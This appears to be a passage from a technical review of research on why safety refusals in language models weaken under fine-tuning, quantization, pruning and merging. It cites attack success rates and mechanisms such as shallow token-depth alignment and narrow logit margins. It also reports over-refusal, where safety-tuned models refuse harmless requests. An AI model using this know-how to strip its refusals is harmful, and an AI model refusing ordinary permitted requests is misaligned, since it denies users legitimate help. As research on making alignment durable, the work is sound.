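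In the safety-trained versions, the plain request was closer to the request with a refusal attached than to the request with a compliant answer attached. The reverse was true in the versions without safety training. The gap between the two distances was also larger in the safety-trained versions and was large from the earliest layers, whereas in the other versions it grew gradually over the first eight layers.

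Li and Kim describe this evidence as "necessary but not enough", because safety tuning may also make subtler changes that their hypothesis leaves out. Their caution seems right, and the evidence may be even weaker than they suggest. A safety-trained model refuses the plain request, so its activations should resemble those for a text that contains a refusal, even if the model understands in detail why the request is harmful. Ten tokens are also too few to show whether the model holds its direction through a long answer, and Li and Kim attribute jailbreaks to models that hold it only briefly.

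The small share of units that matter mainly for safety has been taken as further evidence that safety training teaches a model only when to refuse. But in tests by Orgad and colleagues, DPO seems to have reorganized the weights behind Olmo 3's harmful answers, and learning only when to refuse would not obviously require that change.

### Putting refusals in the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how much of alignment is superficial. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, they changed only the last step of the base Llama-2 model and looked at how much of the chat model's behaviour appeared. At each position, the network produces a vector $h$ and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to score every token in the vocabulary. They froze everything that produces $h$ and trained only an addition $\Delta W$, so that the scores $(W + \Delta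 W)h$ would give nearly the same probabilities as the chat model. They call whatever the addition can capture superficial knowledge, because it changes which token the model picks without changing how it processes the text.

| Llama-2-7B | Base | Base with new last layer | Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers to harmful requests | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
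| Correct answers to school mathematics problems | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |

The new last layer eliminated the harmful answers but produced only about half of the improvement in mathematics. In one example, the base model with the new layer laid out a shopping problem step by step, as the chat model did, but then added up the prices incorrectly. Results for a Qwen model were similar. For Mistral-7B, the new layer reduced harmful answers from 92% to 12%, compared with 6% for the aligned version.

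The last layer's only input is $h$, so the base model's activations must already differ between requests that call for a refusal and requests that don't, at least for requests like those in the test. This is good evidence for Li and Kim's starting assumption. But Chen and colleagues took their training and test requests from the same collection, AdvBench, so the last layer might not do as well on other kinds of harmful request. A "superficial" change can also involve many parameters. With Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the addition has about 131 million entries, or 2% of the model.

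Chen and colleagues also found that base and chat models diverge most in the first ten or so tokens. The new last layer brought this early divergence close to zero, but later differences were harder to remove. The early peak also occurs in responses other than refusals. In the shopping problem, tuning replaced the base model's opening heading with "To find", and an orderly solution followed. Some of the pattern that Qi and colleagues measured may therefore reflect how tuned models open any response.

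Chen and colleagues then tested whether the extracted knowledge could repair a model that had lost its refusals. Fine-tuning changes $h$, so they needed a correction that did not depend on it. They learned a linear map that predicts, from the base model's highest token scores, the difference between the chat model's scores and the base model's. They then applied this map to the damaged model's outputs. Fine-tuning had raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of harmful responses from 0% to 96%. The correction lowered it to 8%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 46.6% to 45.6%. After milder damage from fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the correction reduced harmful responses from 20% to 5%.

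The correction undid about 92% of the damage in one case and 75% in the other. These rates count only responses that the judge scored 5 out of 5, the worst score, so a partly harmful response could count as safe. In the more severe case, however, the average score after the correction was 1.38 on a scale that starts at 1. If 8% of the responses scored 5, the rest must have averaged less than 1.1, so few of them could have been partly harmful.

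The correction learned from the 7B models also reduced the Llama-2-13B base model's rate of harmful answers from 80% to 0%, although that model had never had safety tuning to restore. The correction adds refusals whether or not a model had them before, much as a refusal prefix does. The repair therefore does not show that fine-tuning had removed only superficial knowledge.

### The pull of the pretraining data

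A model reads far more text in pretraining than in safety tuning. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this imbalance makes tuned models return towards their pretraining behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity.

One argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A good compressor uses short codes for likely text, and a token with probability $p$ needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text, and a model with limited capacity does best overall by compressing its largest dataset well.

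Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data, and $D_3$ a still smaller set used for later fine-tuning. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses the first two, after an adjustment that makes them comparable. The theorem relates how fast they change as $D_3$ grows:

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|} \gg 1, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|} \ll 1.$$

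The $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If there is a thousand times as much pretraining data as alignment data, further training changes the fit to the alignment data on the order of a thousand times faster than the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, but the weaker spring, which represents the alignment data, stretches much further.

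The proof needs strong assumptions. The vocabulary has only two tokens, the datasets are independent, and each dataset is a branching tree of possible texts, of which a model learns only the top levels. The probabilities in every tree are also assumed to follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution, which Ji and colleagues call the theory's main limitation. Their use of signs is confusing because they define the adjusted rate so that it rises when compression improves, but then interpret a rise as a loss of performance.

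A larger problem is that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together. Developers train real models on them in sequence, and the most recent data can have a disproportionate effect. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates. The theorem makes it plausible that a small dataset has a weak effect, but it doesn't describe sequential training, so the evidence for elasticity comes mainly from the experiments.

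Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during the fine-tuning of Llama-2 and Llama-3 models and collected responses from each. They then trained later checkpoints on the responses of earlier ones, and vice versa. The first direction gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap was sometimes tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. They conclude that models resist moving away from pretraining. But the two directions use different target texts, and the earlier checkpoints' responses may simply be easier to predict.

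In the second, more informative experiment, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B were tuned on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and then on smaller amounts of unsafe data. Models tuned on more safe examples started out safer but lost that safety faster, before the decline levelled off. The same thing happened when the task was to write positive or negative film reviews. Among Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial drop was faster in the larger ones. It was also faster in TinyLlama checkpoints trained on more pretraining data.

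Unsafe training data would make a model less safe even if pretraining had no influence, and larger models may just learn faster from any data. The TinyLlama result is harder to explain without some influence from pretraining, since those checkpoints were the same size. The spring comparison seems to predict that more safety data would make a stiffer spring and a slower decline, but the decline was faster. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that a model with more safe training has moved further from its starting point, so it has further to fall back.

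### Where the explanations disagree

Much of the evidence fits all three explanations. A model that learned one choice from a small amount of data, and expresses it in its opening words, would produce most of the results so far. The explanations differ more in what they imply would keep refusals intact.

Shallow depth does not seem to be the whole problem. Qi and colleagues trained a Llama-2 model that could start refusing late in an answer. It lost less safety during benign fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning still broke its refusals. Limiting how much fine-tuning could change a model's predictions for the first five tokens preserved most refusals, even when the data were harmful. These results suggest that refusal in such models depends mostly on the opening tokens, and that extending it to later tokens does not by itself make it durable.

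Ji and colleagues scored the safety and sentiment of outputs in their fine-tuning experiments. Those scores can't distinguish elasticity, a pull back towards pretraining, from new training simply overwriting old training, because a model can become less safe without becoming more like its base model. A better test would be to fine-tune an aligned model on harmless data about an unrelated subject, then compare its responses to harmful requests with those of its own base model. The responses should move back towards the base model's if pretraining exerts a pull, but drift in a direction that depends on the new data if new training simply overwrites the old.

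Researchers can also change what the model would return to by filtering its pretraining data. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on invented medical facts linking drugs to outcomes. A request counted as harmful if it asked which drug would cause a dangerous outcome. They removed every training sentence that went from a dangerous outcome to its cause, but kept sentences in the other direction, such as "drug B leads to heart failure". After safety tuning and then benign fine-tuning, the model still answered 43.2% of the harmful requests. Its training data contained no such answers, so it must have inferred them from the facts that remained. If there is a pull towards pretraining, it is therefore towards everything the model can infer from the data, which the relative sizes of the datasets don't determine.

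Removing every mention of dangerous outcomes brought the figure close to zero but lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73% to 54%. Li and colleagues had more success when they inserted a short safety judgement after each passage of the pretraining text and trained the model to write such judgements in its responses too. After benign fine-tuning, the model answered only 2.2% of harmful requests, and its accuracy on harmless questions was 75%. This method makes safety part of pretraining, which should help if elasticity is the problem. It also gives the model repeated chances to stop partway through an answer, as the token-depth explanation suggests it needs. Comparing it with a model that learns to write the judgements only during tuning would help show which of the two matters more.

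## Why capability survives when refusals weaken

Fine-tuning can remove many of a model's refusals while barely changing its scores on ordinary tasks. Li and Kim fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. According to a classifier, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe response rose from about 1% to 51%. Accuracy changed by less than three points on nine of ten benchmarks, but fell from 76% to 67% on the tenth, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K.

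### Keeping a model able and keeping it safe

People who modify a model usually use methods designed to keep it good at ordinary tasks, but these methods mostly don't account for whether it still refuses harmful requests. Fine-tuning, for example, lowers the model's loss on the new data. If that data contains no harmful requests, an update can turn refusals into compliance without raising the loss. Most other abilities have more protection. Every example in Dolly requires the model to parse a request and write grammatical sentences, and many require general knowledge, so an update that damaged those abilities would raise the loss. Dolly contains little mathematics, which may be why the model got worse at it. Refusals may therefore be fragile partly because the new data doesn't exercise them.

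Compression works similarly, since a sample of ordinary text usually guides it too. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that quantization methods give extra precision to weights that matter for code and chat, but nothing directs them to protect the weights that keep a model from producing stereotypes unprompted. The same argument should apply to refusals if the sample contains no harmful requests.

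Capability also survives because people discard the models that lose it. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, observes that people usually check only capability in a 4-bit copy. Kaya had to exclude one 4-bit build from the analysis because it was so badly damaged. Deletion experiments involve a similar selection. Wei and colleagues tried many cut-offs and looked for those that removed refusals with little loss of accuracy. Some modifications, such as skipping layers, can lower accuracy as well as weaken refusals. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability and robustness separately rather than as a single safety score.

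### Narrow and wide margins

Some of a model's choices may also be harder to change than others. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. If it always picks the token with the highest logit, its choice changes only when another token's logit becomes the highest. The margin is the gap between the two highest logits.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that some modification lowers both margins by 0.8.

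| Prompt | Leader | Runner-up | Margin before | Margin after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A request for a housebreaking guide | "I" (as in "I cannot"), 12.0 | "Here", 11.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| The capital of France | "Paris", 15.0 | "Lyon", 9.0 | 6.0 | 5.2 |

The model now begins its response to the harmful request with "Here" and probably goes on to write the guide. It still answers "Paris", so a geography test would show no damage. If these pairs were the only options, the probability of the refusal would have fallen from 62% to 43%, and the probability of "Paris" from 99.8% to 99.5%.

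Real modifications disturb each margin by a different amount. A simple model treats the disturbance as random noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. A choice with margin $m$ then flips with probability

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi(-m/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With $\sigma = 1$, the refusal flips 31% of the time and "Paris" about once in a billion.

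The formula fits some real decisions well. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that when reward models, which choose between two responses, were quantized, between 88.9% and 100% of the changed choices had an original margin below $2\sigma$ across 30 combinations of model and quantization method. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports that compressing a small text encoder also mostly changed low-margin decisions. Compression changed more of the encoder's decisions on public datasets than on its own family of test items, in large part because 59% of its decisions on the public datasets had margins below one, compared with only 4% on its own family. If language models behave similarly, a refusal may be less secure when a harmful request has an unfamiliar form.

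There is less direct evidence on refusals. Kaya describes a study by Razan and Shivam (2026), who measured margins at the first token of the response. The refusals that broke under 4-bit quantization were those with the smallest margins at full precision, but quantization caused more changes than random noise predicted. In Kaya's own experiments, 4-bit quantization made one of three small chat models comply with harmful requests more often and another less often. When Kaya replaced the rounding errors with shuffled or random errors of the same size, the average change was close to zero. So quantization can push many margins in the same direction, unlike zero-mean noise.

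Margins on ordinary tasks shrink too. *HiFA4* (2026) compares models before and after 4-bit quantization on benchmark questions that both versions answered correctly. The gap between the top two logits was noticeably smaller after quantization. An accuracy score could not have revealed this loss, because the comparison included only questions that both versions got right.

Accuracy can also stay nearly the same when individual answers change. In one test in *The Vulnerability Window*, 4-bit rounding changed 6.37% of Qwen2.5-7B's choices between pairs of responses, but accuracy moved by only 0.07 points because nearly as many choices became right as became wrong. Refusal rates leave less room for such cancellation. If a model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests, it can gain at most two refusals to offset any it loses.

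None of this shows that refusals in general have narrow margins. Ferrara found that Qwen3.6-27B refused 98% of directly harmful requests at every precision tested, from 16 bits per weight down to 1.13, while its accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 95% to 88% at the lowest precision. (The 1.13-bit version was built separately as a low-bit model, so compression alone may not explain its results.) Ferrara infers that safety training gives refusals of overtly harmful requests wide margins, but did not measure them. Without such measurements the explanation is nearly circular, because the only evidence of a behaviour's margin is whether the behaviour survived. A better test would measure the margins of refusals and factual answers in the same model, use them to predict which would fail, and then modify the model.

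A model's refusals might also fail together. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) argues heuristically that if a single layer decides every refusal, the refusals should have similar margins, so a disturbance large enough to flip one would flip many.

### What refusals share with other abilities

Besides deleting weights, Wei and colleagues measured how far refusals and ordinary answers rely on the same ones in each layer of Llama-2-7B-chat. They took the 5% of weights that scored highest on refusals, $A$, and the 5% that scored highest on ordinary answers, $B$, and computed the Jaccard index:

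$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The Jaccard index is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 100 weights each that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. Two sets chosen at random, each with 5% of the model's weights, would have an index of about 0.026.

They also compared directions in each layer's output. Let the columns of $U^s$ be the 100 perpendicular directions that matter most for refusals, and those of $U^u$ the 100 that matter most for ordinary answers. The subspace similarity is

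$$\phi(U^u, U^s) = \frac{\lVert (U^u)^\top U^s \rVert_F^2}{100}.$$

The numerator adds up the squared cosines between every direction in one set and every direction in the other. The score is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are entirely perpendicular. Random sets in a 4,096-dimensional space would score about 0.024.

Both measures of overlap between safety and utility were lower in MLP blocks than in attention blocks, though the overlap varied between layers. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety and utility are more separate in MLP blocks. Damage to an MLP block might therefore be more likely to weaken refusals while leaving other abilities intact, but overlap scores alone can't establish that.

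Li and Kim classed about 71% of Llama-2's units as complex, meaning that they serve both safety and utility. This figure isn't directly comparable with the much lower overlap Wei and colleagues found, because the Jaccard index covers only the highest-scoring weights. Li and Kim classed the units with the lowest combined scores as redundant, those with the most lopsided scores as safety or utility units, and all the rest as complex. The 71%, like the share of safety units, therefore depends on their cut-offs.

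The results fit a network with a large shared part and two smaller specialized parts, one for safety and one for utility. This would explain why deleting the safety units removed refusals and little else. But deleting the utility units ruined accuracy, so this structure alone doesn't make utility more robust than safety. Utility probably survives most modifications because the training data and the choice of what to prune protect the units it needs.

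### Units that change role

Li and Kim sorted Llama-2-7B-Chat's units again after fine-tuning the model on Dolly. Safety units had originally made up 1.3% of the model's units, and about two thirds of them (0.85 percentage points) had become complex units. Half of the redundant units had also become complex, and a small share of the complex units now served only utility. In their discussion, Li and Kim describe safety units as turning into utility units, but their diagram shows that most became complex units.

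A complex unit still contributes to safety, but it may do so less effectively once it takes on a second function, which could be how refusals weaken. The sorting doesn't show this, because it identifies which abilities a unit contributes to without measuring how well it supports them. The change in function may also accompany the loss of refusals without causing it.

Li and Kim used the same method to see where the safety units had come from. In the base model, 85.1% of the units served utility and 14.9% were redundant. Nearly all the safety units in the chat model had been utility units. About four fifths of the redundant units were still redundant after alignment. Li and Kim attribute the alignment tax to alignment taking over units that the model was using for something else.

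Some of that takeover comes from how the units were categorized. The base model had no refusals to test, so Li and Kim sorted its units into only two kinds. Any utility unit that later helped write refusals was therefore counted as having changed role, even if it was doing the same work as before. This probably explains much of the 68% of the network that moved from utility to complex, since writing a refusal also requires grammar. The idle redundant units are better evidence that alignment doesn't use all the available capacity.

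### The alignment tax

To measure the tax, researchers compare a model with itself before safety training. If $J(\theta_0)$ is its score on ordinary tasks before and $J(\theta)$ its score afterwards, the change is

$$\Delta = J(\theta) - J(\theta_0),$$

and the tax is the size of the drop if $\Delta$ is negative. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses this definition for reasoning ability. The losses can be broad. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that RLHF weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and that merging models was the best of the remedies they tried.

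Li and Kim tested whether redundant units could serve as an "alignment budget". In the original LLaMA 7B, they trained only the 20% of units they judged redundant, froze the rest, and compared the result with ordinary training of all the weights.

| LLaMA 7B | GSM8K (mathematics) | MMLU (broad knowledge) | Helpfulness, first turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 9.2% | 32.2% | 1.3 |
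| All weights trained | 8.8% | 37.8% | 2.8 |
| Redundant units only | 13.4% | 33.7% | 3.5 |

Li and Kim present training only the redundant units as a way to avoid the "alignment tax", the capability a model loses when it is aligned. The mathematics score did improve, but full training had lowered it by less than half a point, so there was little loss to prevent. The method also lost most of full training's improvement on MMLU. Li and Kim trained on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, with no separate safety data. They expect the result to hold for safety training because they regard safety as part of general alignment, but they did not train refusals this way.

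If safety training builds refusals out of units that did nothing for ordinary text, where changes disrupt the model least, compression might remove those refusals more easily. The units would still have no effect on ordinary text after training, so an engineer who used that effect to choose what to prune would judge them useless and might cut them first.

Safety training has caused larger losses of capability in reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) describes models that became less safe during reasoning training and then went through safety training to restore their refusals. Training on direct refusals worked, but it lowered reasoning accuracy by 15.16 points in a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters and by 14.64 points in the LIMO model. Training on SafeChain, a dataset whose safe responses include reasoning, reduced accuracy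 less but also restored less safety.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes losses this large to safety examples written by people or other models, which don't resemble what the model itself would write, so a shortage of units may not be the main cause. Rewriting the examples to match the model's own style improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for one dataset and 21.2% for another, relative to ordinary fine-tuning, and kept the safety gains. The loss of reasoning also tended to grow with the mismatch. If this explanation is right, much of the loss comes from teaching the model an unfamiliar way of writing, which better data can avoid. *SAVeR²* instead uses reinforcement learning on moderately difficult examples, with safety rewards that can be checked automatically.

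Putting alignment data into pretraining seems to reduce capability less. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text that included about 1% synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems. Average performance on seven benchmarks fell by at most four points. In a test with two options per question, the base model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, down from 45%. But the questions concerned deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour, so the result doesn't show how much capability a model loses when it is trained to refuse.

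### Refusing too much

Standard benchmarks can also miss a model that has become too cautious. Bianchi and colleagues trained a LLaMA model with 2,000 safety examples, or 9% of its data, though 3% would have been enough to make it much safer. The model refused far too many harmless requests, and might not have told a user how to kill weeds. Yet its scores on three standard benchmarks were within about a third of a point of those for the model trained without safety examples.

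The 50 harmless questions in the over-refusal test came from an early version of XSTest, a set of prompts worded like dangerous ones. Some use a violent word figuratively, as in "killing time", and others ask about discrimination against an imaginary group. A model that refuses them has probably learned to react to wording more than to harm. Bianchi and colleagues found another sign of this when safety training on questions such as "How do I break into a house?" did less to stop the model from following harmful instructions than training on the same requests worded as instructions. So a model can refuse too many harmless requests and still follow harmful ones.

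Margins help explain why more safety training doesn't simply fix fragile refusals. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines a margin for whole responses:

$$m(x) = \log p(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log p(\text{helpful answer} \mid x).$$

A positive margin means that the model gives the refusal a higher probability than the helpful answer. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the margin is 0.5 for a request for a housebreaking guide and −1 for a question about where to shoot a photo. Training that adds 2 to both margins raises the first to 2.5, which makes that refusal much more secure, but it also raises the second to 1, so the model is now more likely to refuse the photo question than answer it. To strengthen refusals of harmful requests without also causing refusals of harmless ones, training has to widen the gap between their margins.

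Requests near the boundary cause both kinds of error. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tests an intervention meant to restore refusals across many languages. In all three models, the harmful requests that the model still failed to refuse were closer to a classifier's boundary than those the intervention corrected. The harmless requests that the intervention caused the model to refuse were also closer to the boundary than those it still answered.

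Compression can also move a model towards over-refusal. Kaya found that a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts 10.3 percentage points less often than the original. Its refusal rate also rose by 5.7 points on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, but hardly changed on plainly worded harmless requests.

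## How further training, distillation and merging weaken refusals

Training an aligned model on new data can weaken its refusals even if the data contains nothing harmful. How much they weaken depends on the training method and settings at least as much as on the data.

### Fine-tuning on ordinary data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instructions. For GPT-3.5 they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which trains the model on a customer's examples without releasing the weights. One dataset, Alpaca, has about 50,000 instructions with responses written by an older OpenAI model. The other, Dolly, has nearly 15,000 examples from employees of the company Databricks. The researchers first removed examples that touched on safety, about 1,900 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly,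 to imitate a developer who hadn't thought about safety.

They tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. Many later papers use this set, now called HEx-PHI. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that scored 5, which means they fully did what the request asked.

| Model and data | Before | After one pass through the data |
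| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Each dataset has its own system prompt, so the same model has two "before" figures. The researchers used the same prompt before and after training, so a change of prompt can't explain the increases. The size of the increases does depend on the test. On AdvBench, using a list of refusal phrases to detect refusals, training on Alpaca raised Llama-2's ASR from 0% to only 5.2%.

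Refusals of requests involving malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the weakest after benign fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety data may have covered these categories less well, or that the pretraining data may be responsible. Training on ordinary writing tasks may also weaken refusals to write campaign material more than refusals to help with weapons, because campaign requests look more like ordinary writing tasks.

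Training on Alpaca also made GPT-3.5 less capable, lowering its score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, from 8.00 to 6.68. More passes through the data did not make either model much more harmful. Llama-2's rate of harmful answers was 16.7% after three passes and 13.0% after five, perhaps because an overfitted model writes worse answers of every kind, including harmful ones. The learning rate and batch size mattered more. With a learning rate 2.5 times as high and batches an eighth of the size, a single pass raised the rate to 46.4%.

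When the training data does contain compliance with harmful requests, even a small amount can remove most of a model's refusals.

Newer models have the same problem. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both from 2024, on only 100 examples from Alpaca. On HEx-PHI, the ASR rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen. These increases can't be compared directly with the earlier results from 50,000 examples, because the later study used a different judge, a higher learning rate and five passes through the data.

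The Qwen result is the better example of refusals failing while other abilities survive. Qwen's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 74.3% to 69.7%. Llama's fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, and to 28.0% after training on 5,000 examples. Guessing would score 25%, so by then Llama had lost much of its general ability as well as its refusals.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether refusals are more fragile than other things a model has learned. They trained the models on science questions, then on the 100 Alpaca examples, and Llama's accuracy on the science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%. But Llama had scored 92.6% before any of this training, so it already knew the science, and a newly learned skill is a fairer comparison for refusals. Training raised Qwen's score on a test about news articles from 32.1 to 39.4, and the score was still 37.9 after the Alpaca examples. This supports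 the idea that refusals are unusually fragile, but it is only one model and one task, and Llama lost more than it had gained on the same test.

### Full fine-tuning, LoRA, adapters and prefixes

Like LoRA, adapters and prefix tuning freeze the original weights. An adapter is a small trainable module inserted into the network, while prefix tuning learns a set of vectors that the model processes as if they came before the user's text. All three methods can still change how the model responds to a harmful request, even though, unlike full fine-tuning, they leave the weights behind its refusals unchanged.

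Qi and colleagues found that training only a small set of parameters did not protect Llama-2's refusals. After training on Alpaca, the model gave harmful responses to 16.1% of requests with full fine-tuning, 25.2% with LoRA, 26.4% with an adapter and 24.8% with prefix tuning. The comparison isn't controlled, because each method ran with its own recommended settings. Full fine-tuning used batches of 128 examples and the others used batches of 16. When full fine-tuning also used batches of 16, the rate was 23.6%, which is about five fewer harmful responses out of 330 than with LoRA, and the learning rates still differed.

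Li and Kim concluded from these figures and their own tests on Dolly that the lighter methods do more damage than full fine-tuning. On Dolly they report 27.2% for LoRA, 27.9% for an adapter and 26.5% for prefix tuning, compared with 18.78% for full fine-tuning. The last figure is doubtful and may be a copying error, because Qi and colleagues got the same figure from a dataset of questions about images and 12.1% from Dolly. Either way, the batch-size problem remains for Alpaca.

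In the newer models LoRA did much less damage than full fine-tuning:

| ASR on HEx-PHI | Before | 100 Alpaca examples | 5,000 Alpaca examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

LoRA protected both models when there was little data, but Llama lost much of that protection after 5,000 examples. Guo and colleagues attribute this loss to small changes that accumulate. The 2023 tests used about 50,000 examples, so the two papers may be compatible. LoRA also preserved nearly all of the models' general knowledge, which suggests that the full fine-tuning in this study was much more disruptive overall. To find out whether LoRA is safer in itself, researchers would have to compare models that had learned the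 new task equally well under each method.

### Gradient conflict

One explanation for the damage is that a few training examples cause most of it. Suppose that $L_r$ is the loss on refusals of harmful requests and $g_r$ is its gradient. Training on an ordinary example with gradient $g_i$ moves the weights $\theta$ by $-\eta g_i$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a small step,

$$L_r(\theta - \eta g_i) \approx L_r(\theta) - \eta\, g_i \cdot g_r.$$

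Learning the example makes refusals more likely if $g_i \cdot g_r$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, in which case the two gradients conflict. A harmless example can conflict with refusals because of its form. For instance, training on a response that starts straight away with a list of instructions makes the model more likely to begin other responses the same way.

If conflict were the main cause, developers could keep a model safe by leaving out the conflicting examples. Guo and colleagues tested this by ranking Alpaca examples with two existing methods, then training models on the 100 that conflicted least. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two versions of it that they had given extra safety training. Both versions had an attack success rate of 0% before training on the Alpaca examples.

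| ASR after 100 examples | Random | Low conflict, method 1 | Low conflict, method 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruct model | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

In the best case, choosing low-conflict examples lowered the ASR from 83.0% to 54.2%, and the ASR never fell below 52%. For the model with the most safety training, examples chosen by the second method did about seven points worse than random ones, although the paper describes that method as showing the same overall trend. Some of this gap could be due to chance, because another set of runs on 100 random examples gave 59.6% for that model instead of 63.4%.

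Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how much refusals weaken but isn't necessary for them to weaken. This seems right in practice, since none of the selected sets was safe to train on. But the test doesn't quite establish that conflict is unnecessary, because the 100 examples that conflict least with refusals may still conflict with them. The ranking also depends on gradients at one set of weights, and gradients change during training, so an example that was neutral at the start may not stay neutral.

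### A broken route to the refusal

Guo and colleagues propose that the fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests, but that the last layers no longer turn this recognition into a refusal. Part of their evidence is a measure of how sensitive refusals are to changes in each part of the network. Let $g_i$ now be the gradient of the log-probability of the refusal to request $i$, taken for the weights in one matrix. They computed the Fisher matrix

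$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^\top$$

and its largest eigenvalue, which they call sharpness. If sharpness is high, there is some direction in which a small change to the weights alters the refusals a lot.

Extra safety training lowered the sharpness of refusals by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it again at the end of the network, by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer's MLP output matrix. In the same matrix, the sharpness of answers to science questions rose by a factor of only 1.2. The researchers think this shows that fine-tuning made the path to refusal fragile.

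The increase in sharpness may only reflect that the model refuses less. Gradients are tiny for tokens the model already expects, so a model that is almost certain to refuse has low sharpness. Once fine-tuning makes refusals less likely, the gradients grow, so sharpness would rise as a result of the damage, whatever caused that damage. This objection doesn't explain why sharpness increased only in the last layers while the middle ones became even flatter, so the location of the increase may still be informative.

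A second experiment copied activations between the model before fine-tuning and the model after it. Copying the original model's last-layer output into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the refusal margin, the gap between the best refusal token's score and the best compliant token's. But the model does almost nothing after the last layer except convert that output into token scores, so copying it nearly copies the original model's answer, whichever layer the damage was in.

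The strongest evidence comes from computing token scores from each intermediate layer as if it were the last. In the fine-tuned model, the score for refusal tokens still rose through the middle and later layers, but the score for compliant tokens rose earlier and ended higher. So fine-tuning left part of the process that produces refusals in place and strengthened a competing process that produces compliance.

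The researchers also started the damaged models' responses with "I'm sorry", which lowered the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% for the version with 256 safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the version with 10,000. They infer that the safety training survives in the damaged models. This is weak evidence, because Qi, Panda and colleagues found that base models with no safety training also mostly refuse when their responses start with the opening of a refusal.

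### The rebound model

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives an equation for how fast a model gains or loses safety during supervised fine-tuning. In its simplest form, the equation describes a single point in a response. Let $s$ be the probability that the model will finish with a safe response. Let $a_i$ be the probability that the next token is $i$ if the finished response is safe, and $b_i$ the same probability if it is unsafe. Let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$ in the training data.

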